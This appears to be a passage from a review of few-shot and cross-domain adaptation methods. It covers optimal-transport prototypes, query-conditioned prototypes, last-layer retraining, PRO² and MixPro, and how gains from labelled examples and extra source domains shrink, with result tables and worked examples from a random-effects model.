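2. It finds an optimal-transport plan, which is the cheapest way to spread the weight of the support vectors over the queries when longer moves cost more.
3. It replaces each support vector with an average of the query vectors, weighted by the plan.
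4. It averages the replaced vectors by class and classifies the queries as ProtoNet does.

The method also includes a batch-norm update. The next table separates the two parts and gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 20%.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 1-shot | CIFAR-100, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | FEMNIST, 1-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoNet | 30.0 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
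| With batch-norm update | 32.5 | 48.0 | 40.4 | 53.7 | 90.4 |
| With optimal transport | 33.7 | 49.2 | 37.3 | 55.2 | 92.3 |
| With both | 34.0 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 | 93.6 |
| With both, no support-query shift | 85.7 | 88.5 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 99.7 |

Even with both corrections, the shift lowers accuracy by 52 points on 1-shot CIFAR-100 and 15 points on 5-shot miniImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure may overstate the drop, because the accuracy without a shift seems too high. Without a shift, a four-layer network on tiny CIFAR-100 images scores 21 points higher in the 1-shot test than an 18-layer network on much larger miniImageNet images.

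On 5-shot miniImageNet, the full method closes about 44% of the gap between ProtoNet's accuracy and the no-shift accuracy. It closes about 15% on both 1-shot miniImageNet and 5-shot CIFAR-100, and 7% on 1-shot CIFAR-100. These percentages are rough because the no-shift scores are for Transported Prototypes rather than ProtoNet.

The method closes 60% of the gap on FEMNIST, but the test makes this easier. Each task has one query per class, and optimal transport spreads its weight evenly over the queries, so it can nearly pair each support image with one query. In deployment, there is normally no guarantee that the next five queries belong to five different classes.

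Better features recover more of the lost accuracy. In *PGADA*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2022) argue that small disturbances in the images can distort the transport plan. They trained a second network to alter images so that their feature vectors moved as far as possible without changing class, then trained the main network on the altered images. PGADA reached 67.3% accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet, compared with 59.9% for Transported Prototypes. Part of the improvement may come from extra data, since training can use unlabelled test images.

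#### Would a mixed support set help here?

Bennequin and colleagues always take the support set from one domain, so their benchmark can't answer this. The random-effects model suggests that mixing would help. Let m now be the number of support examples per class. The expected squared distance between a class's prototype and the centre of that class in the query's domain is then:

- t²(1 − 1/K) + s²/m if the query's domain is one of the K support domains
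- t²(1 + 1/K) + s²/m if it is not

With t² = 1 and s²/m = 0.1, going from one support domain to twenty raises the error from 0.1 to 1.05 when the support set includes the query's domain. When it doesn't, the error falls from 2.1 to 1.15 because the offsets of the support domains partly cancel out. A developer who can't predict which domains queries will come from therefore has a reason to label examples from many domains.

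The closest labelled test comes from Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning*. They applied one, two or four kinds of corruption to the images in each task, choosing them at random for each support and query image. These are the 5-shot accuracies:

| Corruptions | CIFAR-100, ProtoNet | CIFAR-100, Transported Prototypes | miniImageNet, ProtoNet | miniImageNet, Transported Prototypes |
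| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 44.8 | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 56.5 | 58.1 |

Accuracy fell as the number of corruptions rose, and on CIFAR-100 the advantage of optimal transport shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7. On 1-shot miniImageNet, optimal transport raised accuracy by 4.8 points with one corruption but lowered it by 8.2 points with four.

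This is weak evidence that mixing itself does harm. The experiment appears to stack several corruptions on the same image, which makes both support and query images harder to recognise, regardless of what else is in the support set. Some of the published results also need checking, because several entries for other methods are identical across datasets or numbers of corruptions. A cleaner test would apply one corruption of fixed strength to each image and vary only the number of corruption types in the support set.

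### Prototypes that depend on the query

A method can also build different prototypes for each query, much as CXDA weights unlabelled images differently for each query. Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, tested this with labelled support images. Their support and query images come from the same target domain, so the tests measure the effect of adapting prototypes to each query when there are no other domains to filter out.

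Karania and Maul's method, WIPT, passes one query's feature vector and all the support vectors through a two-layer transformer, which can update each vector using the others. It then averages the transformed support vectors in each class to form a prototype, and finds the prototype nearest to the transformed query. They trained only the transformer, on miniImageNet, and kept the image encoder frozen.

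They used two matched controls with the same encoder: ProtoNet and a "support-only" transformer of the same size that never receives the query. They trained each transformer five times and tested all the methods on the same 1,500 tasks per target: bird species (CUB), satellite images (EuroSAT) and skin lesions (ISIC).

| Target and shots | ProtoNet | Support-only | WIPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
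| CUB, 1-shot | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| EuroSAT, 1-shot | 62.1 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| ISIC, 1-shot | 28.4 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| CUB, 5-shot | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| EuroSAT, 5-shot | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| ISIC, 5-shot | 38.9 | 37.4 | 38.4 |

The only sizeable gain over ProtoNet is 2.1 points on 1-shot EuroSAT. On 5-shot ISIC, WIPT beats the support-only control by 1.0 point in all five runs, but both score below ProtoNet. Adding a transformer lowers performance in that test, and using the query recovers only part of the loss.

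Karania and Maul traced these differences to individual predictions. On 1-shot EuroSAT, WIPT corrects 6.2 of ProtoNet's errors per 100 queries and turns 4.2 correct predictions into errors. With five shots, it corrects 2.2 and introduces 2.9. ProtoNet's error rate falls from 38% with one shot to 17% with five, so there are fewer errors to correct. Most changes involve queries that are almost equally close to two prototypes. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026), which refines prototypes using a whole batch of queries, also reports the most benefit when the estimate from labelled examples is weak, as with one shot.

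Karania and Maul measured the distance between the mean of a class's support vectors and the mean of its 15 query vectors, which we can use to check the noise term in the random-effects model. If both sets of vectors are random samples from one domain, the squared distance should be proportional to 1/shots + 1/15. Going from one shot to five should then halve the distance, since √[(1/5 + 1/15) ÷ (1 + 1/15)] = 0.5. The measured distance fell to 50% of its 1-shot value on all three targets. Extra examples therefore reduce noise as expected under the model, at least when all of them come from the query's domain.

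#### Weighting the support images

Karania and Maul also replaced WIPT's plain class averages with averages weighted by each support image's relevance to the query. On 5-shot EuroSAT, this changed accuracy by less than 0.03 points. Using only the most similar support image lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 77.5%, because one image gives a noisier estimate than an average of five. These results come from one trained model, but they are consistent with the random-effects model, since there are no other domains for the weighting to exclude when every support image comes from the query's domain.

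Query-dependent prototypes can fail badly when support and query images differ. In a side experiment, Karania and Maul added strong noise to the support images of 5-shot miniImageNet tasks and left the queries clean. Scores fell from about 98% to 55.7% for ProtoNet and 47.5% for WIPT. They fixed WIPT's query vector at its value from a run with clean support images, so the result doesn't show exactly how WIPT would perform in normal use.

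#### Training on artificial domains

Perhaps WIPT needs to see varied domains in training before it can adapt well to a new one. To test this, Karania and Maul randomly changed the brightness, contrast, colour and noise of the images in half of the training tasks, applying the same change to support and query images. This did not reliably improve results. The average effect ranged from −0.40 to +0.02 points over the six combinations of target and number of shots, and all six confidence intervals included zero.

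In a smaller trial with one training run, some tasks used different changes for support and query images. The effects ranged from −0.25 to +0.23 points. But support and query images in the test tasks still came from the same domain, so neither experiment shows whether such training would help with a mixed or mismatched support set.

### Choosing which examples to label

A developer who has many unlabelled target images can also choose which ones to label. In *SelectNAdapt*, Dawoud, Carneiro and Belagiannis first train the network further on these unlabelled images. They then sort the images by predicted class and divide each class into as many clusters as there are shots. A person then labels the image nearest the centre of each cluster.

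Typical images should be less noisy than randomly chosen ones, which in the random-effects model means a smaller s². On PACS, the average accuracy over the four target styles was:

| Choice of images | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, original network | 81.6 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| Random, further-trained network | 84.3 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Selected by predicted class, further-trained network | 84.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
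| Selected by true class, further-trained network | 85.6 | 88.4 | 88.6 |

The full method gains 2.9 points over the standard approach with one shot, but the further training accounts for 2.7 of them. Selection by predicted class is at a disadvantage in this comparison because wrong predictions leave some classes with too few examples, while the random sets are balanced. When both sets have balanced classes, selection adds 1.3 points with one shot, 2.5 with five and 0.7 with ten.

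Selection can also do worse than random choice. With one shot, choosing the images that the model was least certain about scored 79.6%, 2 points below random choice. Dawoud and colleagues attribute this to such images lying near class boundaries and so representing their classes poorly. On VisDA, a 12-class benchmark, their own method beat random choice by 5.2 points with one shot but was 1.2 points worse with ten.

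Each PACS target is a single style, so these tests don't show how the method would choose examples from a pool of several domains. In such a pool, its clusters might match the domains, which would spread the labels across all of them. That would help if queries came from every domain, but it would waste labels if they all came from one.

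## How much do the first labelled examples gain, and why do later ones gain less?

On four benchmarks where the model had already been trained on the target's classes, one labelled image per class raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and each later image added less. The gains shrink partly because each new example reduces noise by less than the one before, as in the random-effects model, and partly because extra labels can't supply information that the model's features lack. The number of labels at which accuracy levels off therefore varies widely between targets.

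### The first ten labels per class

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, trained a network on one source domain, then updated all its weights using a few labelled images from a target domain. They did this for every pair of domains in each benchmark and averaged the results. Office31 and OfficeHome contain everyday objects in different styles of picture, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita has wild animals at four camera-trap locations. These are the accuracies in percent:

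| Labels per class | Office31 | OfficeHome | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unadapted) | 77.6 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 29.2 |
| 1 | 82.9 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 48.4 |
| 5 | 90.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 54.6 |
| 10 | – | 77.0 | 74.5 | – |

The first label per class adds about twice as much as the second or third. On OfficeHome, for example, the first adds 5.2 points, the second and third add 3.0 each, the fourth and fifth add 1.5 each, and the sixth through tenth add 0.7 each.

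From one label per class to ten, OfficeHome accuracy rises by about 3.8 points each time the number of labels doubles. At that rate, accuracy would be 70.4% with three labels and 73.2% with five, very close to the measured values. Each later label adds less because each doubling takes twice as many labels as the last, but accuracy shows no sign of a ceiling within this range. VLCS is less regular, perhaps because one label per class means only five images there, and the result had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across random draws.

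Accuracy levels off much sooner on VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real photographs. Ten labels per class raised accuracy from 47.8% to 81.2%, and forty more added only 4.7 points.

Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate using four labels per class, three for training and one for validation, then used the same rate for every size of support set. The 1-shot results therefore depend on a learning rate chosen with more than one label per class.

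The gain also depends on the model's earlier training. On OfficeHome, Lee and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and of the same kind of network after further training on the source domain. Going from one to three target labels per class raised the ImageNet network's accuracy by 18.1 points (42.6% to 60.7%) and the source-trained network's by 3.8 points (62.3% to 66.1%). With no target labels, the source-trained network scored 59.3%, close to the ImageNet network's score with three per class. A large early gain can therefore mean that the model is still learning the classes rather than adjusting to a new domain.

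### A few labels or many unlabelled images?

A developer could instead collect many unlabelled target images. Lee and colleagues tested six methods that use such images to adapt a trained model without access to the source data. Fine-tuning needed about five labels per class to match the best of the six on Office31 and OfficeHome, three on VLCS and one on Terra Incognita. On VisDA, it was still 0.9 points behind with fifty labels per class.

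In those tests, the unlabelled images contained only classes the model knew. Lee and colleagues also tried two less favourable conditions. In one, the unlabelled images included unknown classes. In the other, classes common in the source were rare in the target, and vice versa. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The smaller support set has one label per class (three on VisDA), and the larger has three (ten on VisDA).

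| Condition | Best unlabelled method | Smaller support set | Larger support set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office31, unknown classes | 90.0 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| OfficeHome, unknown classes | 68.5 | 67.5 | 74.8 |
| VisDA, unknown classes | 88.2 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| OfficeHome, imbalanced | 63.1 | 61.6 | 69.0 |
| VisDA, imbalanced | 69.8 | 73.5 | 80.6 |

The larger support set beats the best unlabelled method in four of the five conditions. The smaller one does so in only two, but it beats the average of the six unlabelled methods in all five. The average may be the fairer comparison, because a developer without labels cannot reliably tell which method is best. Choosing settings without labels is also risky. The worst of five learning rates lowered one method's score by 13.5 points on OfficeHome and another's by 50.6 points on Office31.

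The comparison favours labels in one respect, because the support sets have the same number of images from every known class and none from unknown classes, so someone must have already sorted the images. In a real collection with rare classes, finding even one example of each might mean looking through hundreds of photographs.

### Last-layer retraining

Some methods try to get more from each label by changing less of the model. The simplest is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced as deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has two stages:

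1. Train a network in the ordinary way. All its layers except the last turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight for each class.
2. Freeze the features, discard the last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set of labelled examples.

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which most training images show each bird against its usual background. An ordinary network learns features of both the bird and the background, but its last layer puts too much weight on the background. Refitting that layer on images where the background doesn't predict the bird corrects the weights. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that this requires a set with equal numbers of images from each group (each combination of class and background).

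LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining helped even when the retraining set had the same imbalance as the training data. This was puzzling, since such a set contains no new information about the misleading pattern. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets, and compared retraining with a model trained on the two sets combined, which used the same labels. Retraining improved accuracy on the worst group only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. The earlier gains came mostly from steps that improved the balance indirectly, such as giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

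So the gain depends on how the new labels differ from the old ones, as well as how many there are. A support set that repeats the training mixture should add little, even if it is large. But Hill and colleagues used retraining sets much larger than a few-shot support set, and another problem arises with very few examples.

The last layer has too many weights for a support set of a few dozen images to determine. ResNet-50, a common network, produces 2,048 features, so its last layer has 2,048 weights per class. Many different last layers will classify the support set perfectly, and some of them will rely on accidental details of those images.

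### Project and Probe

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, address this by using the source data to reduce the number of features before any target labels come in. Their method, PRO², works as follows:

1. A frozen pre-trained network turns every image into a vector of D numbers, for example 1,024.
2. Using the source data, the method finds the direction in this space that best predicts the label.
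3. It then finds the next most predictive direction at right angles to the first, and continues until it has d directions. The right angles keep each direction from repeating information in the others.
4. It reduces each of the M labelled target examples to d numbers, one for each direction.
5. It fits a linear classifier to these numbers.

The source data, which is plentiful, determines which features to keep, and the scarce target labels determine only how to combine them.

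#### The bound

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the excess error, which is the classifier's expected loss on the target minus that of the best linear classifier using all D features. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants:

excess error ≲ ‖part of the best target classifier outside the d directions‖ + (√d + B√log(1/δ)) / √M

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example. The first term, the bias, measures how much worse the classifier does because the method, relying on source data, discarded directions that the target needs. With no shift, the first direction is enough and the bias is zero. As the shift grows, more of the best target classifier lies outside the first few directions.

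The second term is variance, the error from fitting a classifier to a small sample. It is roughly proportional to √(d/M), so quadrupling the number of labels halves it. Cutting d to a quarter has the same effect and requires no extra labels. The size of the shift doesn't affect this term.

A made-up example shows why d should depend on the shift. Suppose that under a mild shift the bias is 0.10 with one direction and 0 with sixteen, while under a severe shift it is 0.95 with one and 0.20 with sixteen. Taking the variance as exactly √(d/M), the totals are:

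| Shift and number of directions | 64 labels | 1,024 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild, d = 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Mild, d = 16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Severe, d = 1 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Severe, d = 16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

With 64 labels, keeping one direction is better for the mild shift and keeping sixteen is better for the severe one. With 1,024 labels, the only remaining harm comes from keeping too few directions. The third row shows saturation. Sixteen times as many labels barely reduce the error there, because almost all of it is bias.

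Chen and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data with 20 features. With no shift, keeping one direction gave the highest accuracy at every number of labels, while with the most severe shift, keeping all 20 was best. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, keeping few directions also tended to work well when the target kept the misleading pattern from training, and keeping more tended to be better when the target consisted only of images that contradicted it.

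#### One curve that flattens and one that doesn't

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on Living17, which has 17 classes of animals, and on FMoW's satellite images. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | Living17: 1 label | 2 labels | 5 labels | FMoW: 1 label | 2 labels | 5 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 85.7 | 92.7 | 99.2 | 16.3 | 23.6 | 33.3 |
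| DFR | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 17.5 | 24.0 | 35.1 |
| PRO² | 91.2 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 37.2 |

With five labels per class, only 0.8% of answers on Living17 are still wrong, which leaves little room for improvement. The choice of features no longer makes a difference, and random directions do as well as PRO². The advantage of PRO² over DFR shrinks from 4.1 points with one label per class to 0.4 with five.

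On FMoW, accuracy is still rising at five labels per class. The second label adds 8.5 points, and the next three together add another 8.5. The table doesn't show where accuracy would level off, but there is reason to suspect that the features limit it. Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose network without training it on satellite images. With five labels per class, PRO² scored only 4.4 points higher overall than Koh and colleagues' fully trained model did in Africa, its worst region. That model used no labels from the test period. The test conditions may not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that better features could raise accuracy on FMoW more than a few extra labels would.

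Chen and colleagues' table doesn't include an unadapted model, so its results aren't adaptation gains as defined earlier. They show how much the second and fifth labels add, but not how much the first one does.

The label counts in the table also exclude the labels used for tuning. Chen and colleagues tried 54 combinations of d, learning rate and regularisation strength, and chose among them using a labelled validation set from the target. According to the theory, the right d depends on how severe the shift is, which a developer with five labels per class would have to estimate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these settings without extra target information is an open problem.

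### Mixing source and target examples

Xue and colleagues argue that PRO² can discard the features needed to predict target labels, because it selects features using only source data. Their proof uses an example with three feature directions. In the source, each image's label is encoded in direction 1 or direction 2, and direction 3 is pure noise. In the target, each label is encoded in direction 2 or direction 3, and direction 1 is noise. PRO² drops direction 3 because it doesn't help predict source labels. Half the target images then have no usable information about their label, so the mean squared error stays at about 0.5 or higher however many target labels are available.

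In Chen and colleagues' bound, this is bias that no value of M can remove. Keeping all D directions would avoid it, but PRO² would then be equivalent to ordinary last-layer retraining and lose its advantage with few labels. The example is therefore an extreme case of the trade-off Chen and colleagues describe. How much it matters depends on how often real targets need features that were useless in the source.

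Xue and colleagues' own method, MixPro, keeps all the features and reduces noise in another way. It pairs every source example with a randomly chosen support example of the same class and mixes their feature vectors:

mixed vector = (1 − w) × source vector + w × target vector

It then trains a linear classifier on the mixed vectors. Ten thousand source images and four target images give ten thousand mixed vectors, each with some information from the target. The classifier can't simply memorise the details of the four target images, because the source part is different in each vector.

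The weight w works much as it does in the random-effects model. With w = 0 the classifier learns only from the source, and with w = 1 the method becomes last-layer retraining on the target. Xue and colleagues calculated the expected error for a simplified dataset with a misleading feature and found that it was lowest between these extremes. The best w was higher when the shift was more severe, and lower when the target examples were noisier or fewer.

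They compared MixPro with DFR, PRO² and two other methods on eight datasets, using 2 to 16 labelled images per class. MixPro beat the other methods by an average of 4.3 points with two images per class and 3.9 with four. Its lead over DFR was clearest with the smallest support sets, as expected if it helps mainly by reducing noise. PRO² did relatively well when the target contained all groups equally and worse when it contained only the minority groups, a more severe shift. This pattern agrees with both the bound and the criticism.

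These results again depend on settings chosen with a large target validation set. Xue and colleagues also tried using only the support set, training on half of it and validating on the other half. Accuracy mostly fell by less than 10%, and MixPro still performed best. That loss could be larger than the difference between methods, so a developer with very few labels may gain more from choosing settings well than from choosing the best method.

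Xue and colleagues tested a version that stores only the average feature vector of each source class, for use when the source data is no longer available. It did slightly worse than the full method but better than the alternatives.

### Targets further from the source

In 2020, Guo, Codella and colleagues, in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, introduced a benchmark called BSCD-FSL that shows how these curves change with distance from the source. The source is a set of everyday photographs. The four targets are progressively less like them:

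- Photographs of crop diseases are ordinary colour photographs of a specialised subject.
- Satellite images are in colour and show natural scenes, but they have no perspective.
- Close-up images of skin lesions have no perspective and don't show natural scenes.
- Chest X-rays differ in both of these ways and also have no colour.

The classes are new, as is usual in cross-domain few-shot learning, and guessing would score 20%. Guo and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-10) on the source, then fitted a linear classifier on its frozen features. The last two columns of the next table convert their accuracies into points gained per doubling of the labels.

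| Target | 5 labels per class | 20 | 50 | Gain per doubling, 5 to 20 | Gain per doubling, 20 to 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop diseases | 87.5 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 75.7 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Skin lesions | 43.6 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 25.4 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

On the two nearer targets, the accuracy gain per doubling of labels falls by more than half after 20 labels. It falls less on skin lesions and rises on chest X-rays. Accuracy on X-rays is still only 36% with fifty labels per class, but the figures show no sign that it is close to its limit.

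A curve can therefore flatten because few errors remain, and it can still be rising when the model is nearly useless. Going from five to fifty labels removed 73% of the errors on crop diseases but only 14% of those on chest X-rays.

The order of the middle two targets changed when Guo and colleagues also tuned the network's last layer, with gains flattening slightly more on skin lesions than on satellite images. Gains still flattened the most on crop diseases and still sped up on chest X-rays.

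Guo and colleagues also measured how much the source training helped by repeating the test with a network of random weights. On crop diseases, five labels per class with trained features (87.5%) beat fifty with untrained ones (86.6%), so training on everyday photographs helped more than a tenfold increase in labels. On skin lesions, the extra labels helped more, with fifty per class scoring 50.9% on untrained features and five scoring 43.6% on trained ones.

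Distance may not be the whole explanation, because the more distant targets are probably also harder. Trained doctors find it difficult to tell diseases apart on a chest X-ray, and even a network that had learned from X-rays might need many labels to do it. A cleaner test would use the same target for networks trained on sources at different distances from it, as Lee and colleagues did on a small scale with OfficeHome.

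### Results from 2026

Most of the curves above come from studies published between 2020 and 2024, several of which used networks that are small by current standards. In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) extended the range to 100 labels per class and compared older features with newer ones. Their source dataset was DeepFish, which contains underwater images from the Great Barrier Reef labelled only as "fish" or "empty". The target datasets were AQUA20 (20 marine species), Moorea (corals in French Polynesia) and Brackish (animals in a murky Danish fjord).

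They fitted a linear classifier on frozen features from both the source images and the labelled target images. The next table gives the balanced accuracy, averaged over the three targets, for ResNet-50 and for DINOv2, a larger network trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Labels per class | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
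| DINOv2 | 46% | 55% | 68% | 73% | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 46% | 62% | 71% | 76% | 83% | 84% |

The newer features give 11 points higher accuracy with one label per class, but only 1 point higher with fifty or more. Better features can therefore reduce the number of labels needed without changing the final accuracy much.

Both curves start to flatten after about 50 labels, but the average combines targets that behave very differently. With DINOv2, AQUA20 reached 87% with five labels per class and 90% with ten, then stopped improving. These figures imply that the other two targets averaged just under 60% with five labels and about 65% with ten. Brackish reached 83% with 100 labels.

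Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi recommend labelling 10 to 20 images per species, which they describe as enough for reliable use at a new site. That fits AQUA20 well but seems optimistic for the other two targets, since going from 10 to 50 labels raised the average across all three by another 11 points.

The source labels don't name any species, so the first target labels mostly teach the classifier what the classes are. The jump from 11% with no labels to 46% with one therefore doesn't measure adaptation to a new domain. The score at 20 labels per class also leaves out three of Moorea's nine classes, which have fewer than 20 training images and so have none left for testing. If these rare classes were also harder to recognise, leaving them out would explain part of the later rise.

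Segmentation may need fewer labelled images. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports tests on fetal, thyroid and cervical ultrasound scans. The researchers adapted only the part of the network that outlines a structure, using between 1 and 30 labelled scans in total. They stopped at 30 because accuracy had levelled off well before then. Every pixel in a labelled scan has a label, and the task stays the same from scan to scan, so 30 scans may contain much more usable information than 30 labelled photographs of animals.

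## Does training on more source domains leave less for adaptation to do?

Training on more source domains usually leaves less for adaptation to do. The clearest evidence comes from a wristband that turns muscle signals into text. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, trained its handwriting model on groups of 25 to 6,527 people. Twenty minutes of a new user's data roughly halved the 25-person model's error rate, but cut the 6,527-person model's by only 16%. The 6,527-person model was still far more accurate, even before it received any of the user's data.

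Training on more source domains can also increase the gain from adaptation, if the model learns features or a way of adapting that let it improve more from each support example. Experiments on artificial regression tasks show this effect.

### A better start and better features

The random-effects model treated the average over all domains as known. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from the source domains. With S source domains and plenty of data from each, that estimate has an error variance of t²/S, so the unadapted model's expected squared error on a new domain is:

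v = t²(1 + 1/S)

If the developer then adapts with m examples from the new domain and uses the best weight, the same algebra as before gives:

gain = v²/(v + s²/m)

The next table uses t² = 1 and s²/m = 1.

| Source domains (S) | Unadapted error | Gain | Error after adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
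| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As the number of source domains S grows, error falls both with and without adaptation, but it falls further without adaptation, so the gain from adapting shrinks. The gain never reaches zero, because the new domain's own offset can't be estimated from other domains' data. Most of the change happens within the first five or so source domains.

These formulas hold the features fixed, but a network trained on more domains may learn different ones. If domains look more alike in the new features, t² falls and so does the gain. If the new features are less noisy, s² falls and the same examples produce a larger gain. In the bottom row of the table, for instance, cutting s²/m from 1 to 0.25 raises the gain from 0.50 to 0.80. Training on more source domains could therefore raise or lower the gain, depending on which variance it reduces.

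### How the unadapted model changes

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, trained networks on one, two, three and six source domains and tested them on an unseen one. They used PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, which combines four collections of digits. Each dataset has four domains, so holding one out for testing left at most three for training. To get six, they created three artificial domains by applying MixStyle to pairs of real ones.

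They measured the error on the target minus the average training error on the sources. This gap generally shrank as the number of source domains rose, as a bound they derived predicts. But with photographs as the target in PACS, the results fluctuated without a clear trend, and with clipart as the target in Office-Home, the number of sources made less difference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that photographs may resemble one of the other PACS styles, and that the other Office-Home domains may cover clipart poorly. Pre-training could also explain the exception for photographs. Their network was pre-trained, and networks of this kind usually learn from ImageNet photographs, so photographs were probably not a new domain for it.

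A smaller gap between training and target error doesn't always mean a more accurate model. If the target error stays at 30% while the training error rises from 1% to 3%, because several domains are harder to fit than one, the gap falls from 29 to 27 points but the model is no more accurate on the target domain. Adding a real domain presumably also added its images, in which case the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

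#### More domains with the same number of images

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, separated the number of source domains from the total number of training images. They raised the number of domains from 3 to 17 and kept the total number of images fixed, so each domain contributed fewer images as domains were added.

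The images are coloured digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would score only about 75%. Each domain has its own rotation and probability p that an image's colour disagrees with its label. In the target domain, the digits are upright and p is 0.5, so colour doesn't help predict the label.

They compared two methods that make features look similar across domains. CORAL penalises differences in the features' averages and covariances between all the source domains. Their own method, MESSI, divides the network into "experts" and aligns domains mainly where the same expert handles them. These are the target accuracies in percent:

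| Source domains | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL, weakest penalty | 50.8 | 50.8 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| CORAL, strongest penalty | 50.8 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| MESSI | 50.8 | 57.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 73.5 |

Accuracy rises from chance, peaks at nine or eleven domains, and then falls. With CORAL, it ends 2.6 points below its peak under the weakest penalty and 7.9 points below under the strongest.

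Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the alignment. Suppose one feature predicts the label in domains 1 and 2 but is noise in domains 3 and 4, while a second feature does the reverse. A method that requires features to behave identically in all four domains discards useful information. Their tests on PACS support this. A network with experts but no alignment scored 89.1%, compared with 87.1% when all the source domains were aligned and 90.9% with MESSI's selective alignment.

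The digit experiment has no curve for ordinary training, so the late drop may be due more to alignment than to having many domains. We can't tell from this experiment whether an ordinary unadapted model would gain or lose from spreading a fixed number of images over more domains.

The early jump may have more to do with which colours the domains contain than with how many domains there are. In Nguyen and colleagues' numbering, the first domains are all upright, with p rising in steps of 0.1 from zero and 0.5 kept for the target. If they added the domains in that order, colour would match the label in this share of the training images:

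| Source domains | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour matches the label | 90% | 80% | 67% | 56% |

The digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images. A classifier should therefore rely on colour with five domains and on shape with seven, and accuracy does jump between the two. Nguyen and colleagues describe choosing the domains at random rather than in a fixed order. Some random sets of three would make colour uninformative, yet all six versions they tested scored between 50.79% and 50.84% with three domains. If the fixed order is the right explanation, two domains with opposite colour patterns could have removed the misleading colour cue as well as nine did.

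#### Four activities

*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model of mental effort trained on one activity works on another. The researchers recorded heart activity, eye movements and other signals from 83 people during a memory test, a driving simulation and two video games, then trained networks to distinguish high task load from low. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random high-load recording a higher score than a random low-load one, so guessing scores 0.5.

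In six of seven test domains, a network trained on all the activities did significantly better than the average of networks each trained on one activity other than the target. For driving, its AUROC was 0.36 higher. Its confidence scores were also more trustworthy. When networks trained only on the memory test classified driving data, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. For networks trained on all the activities, the difference was between 6 and 11 points on every test domain.

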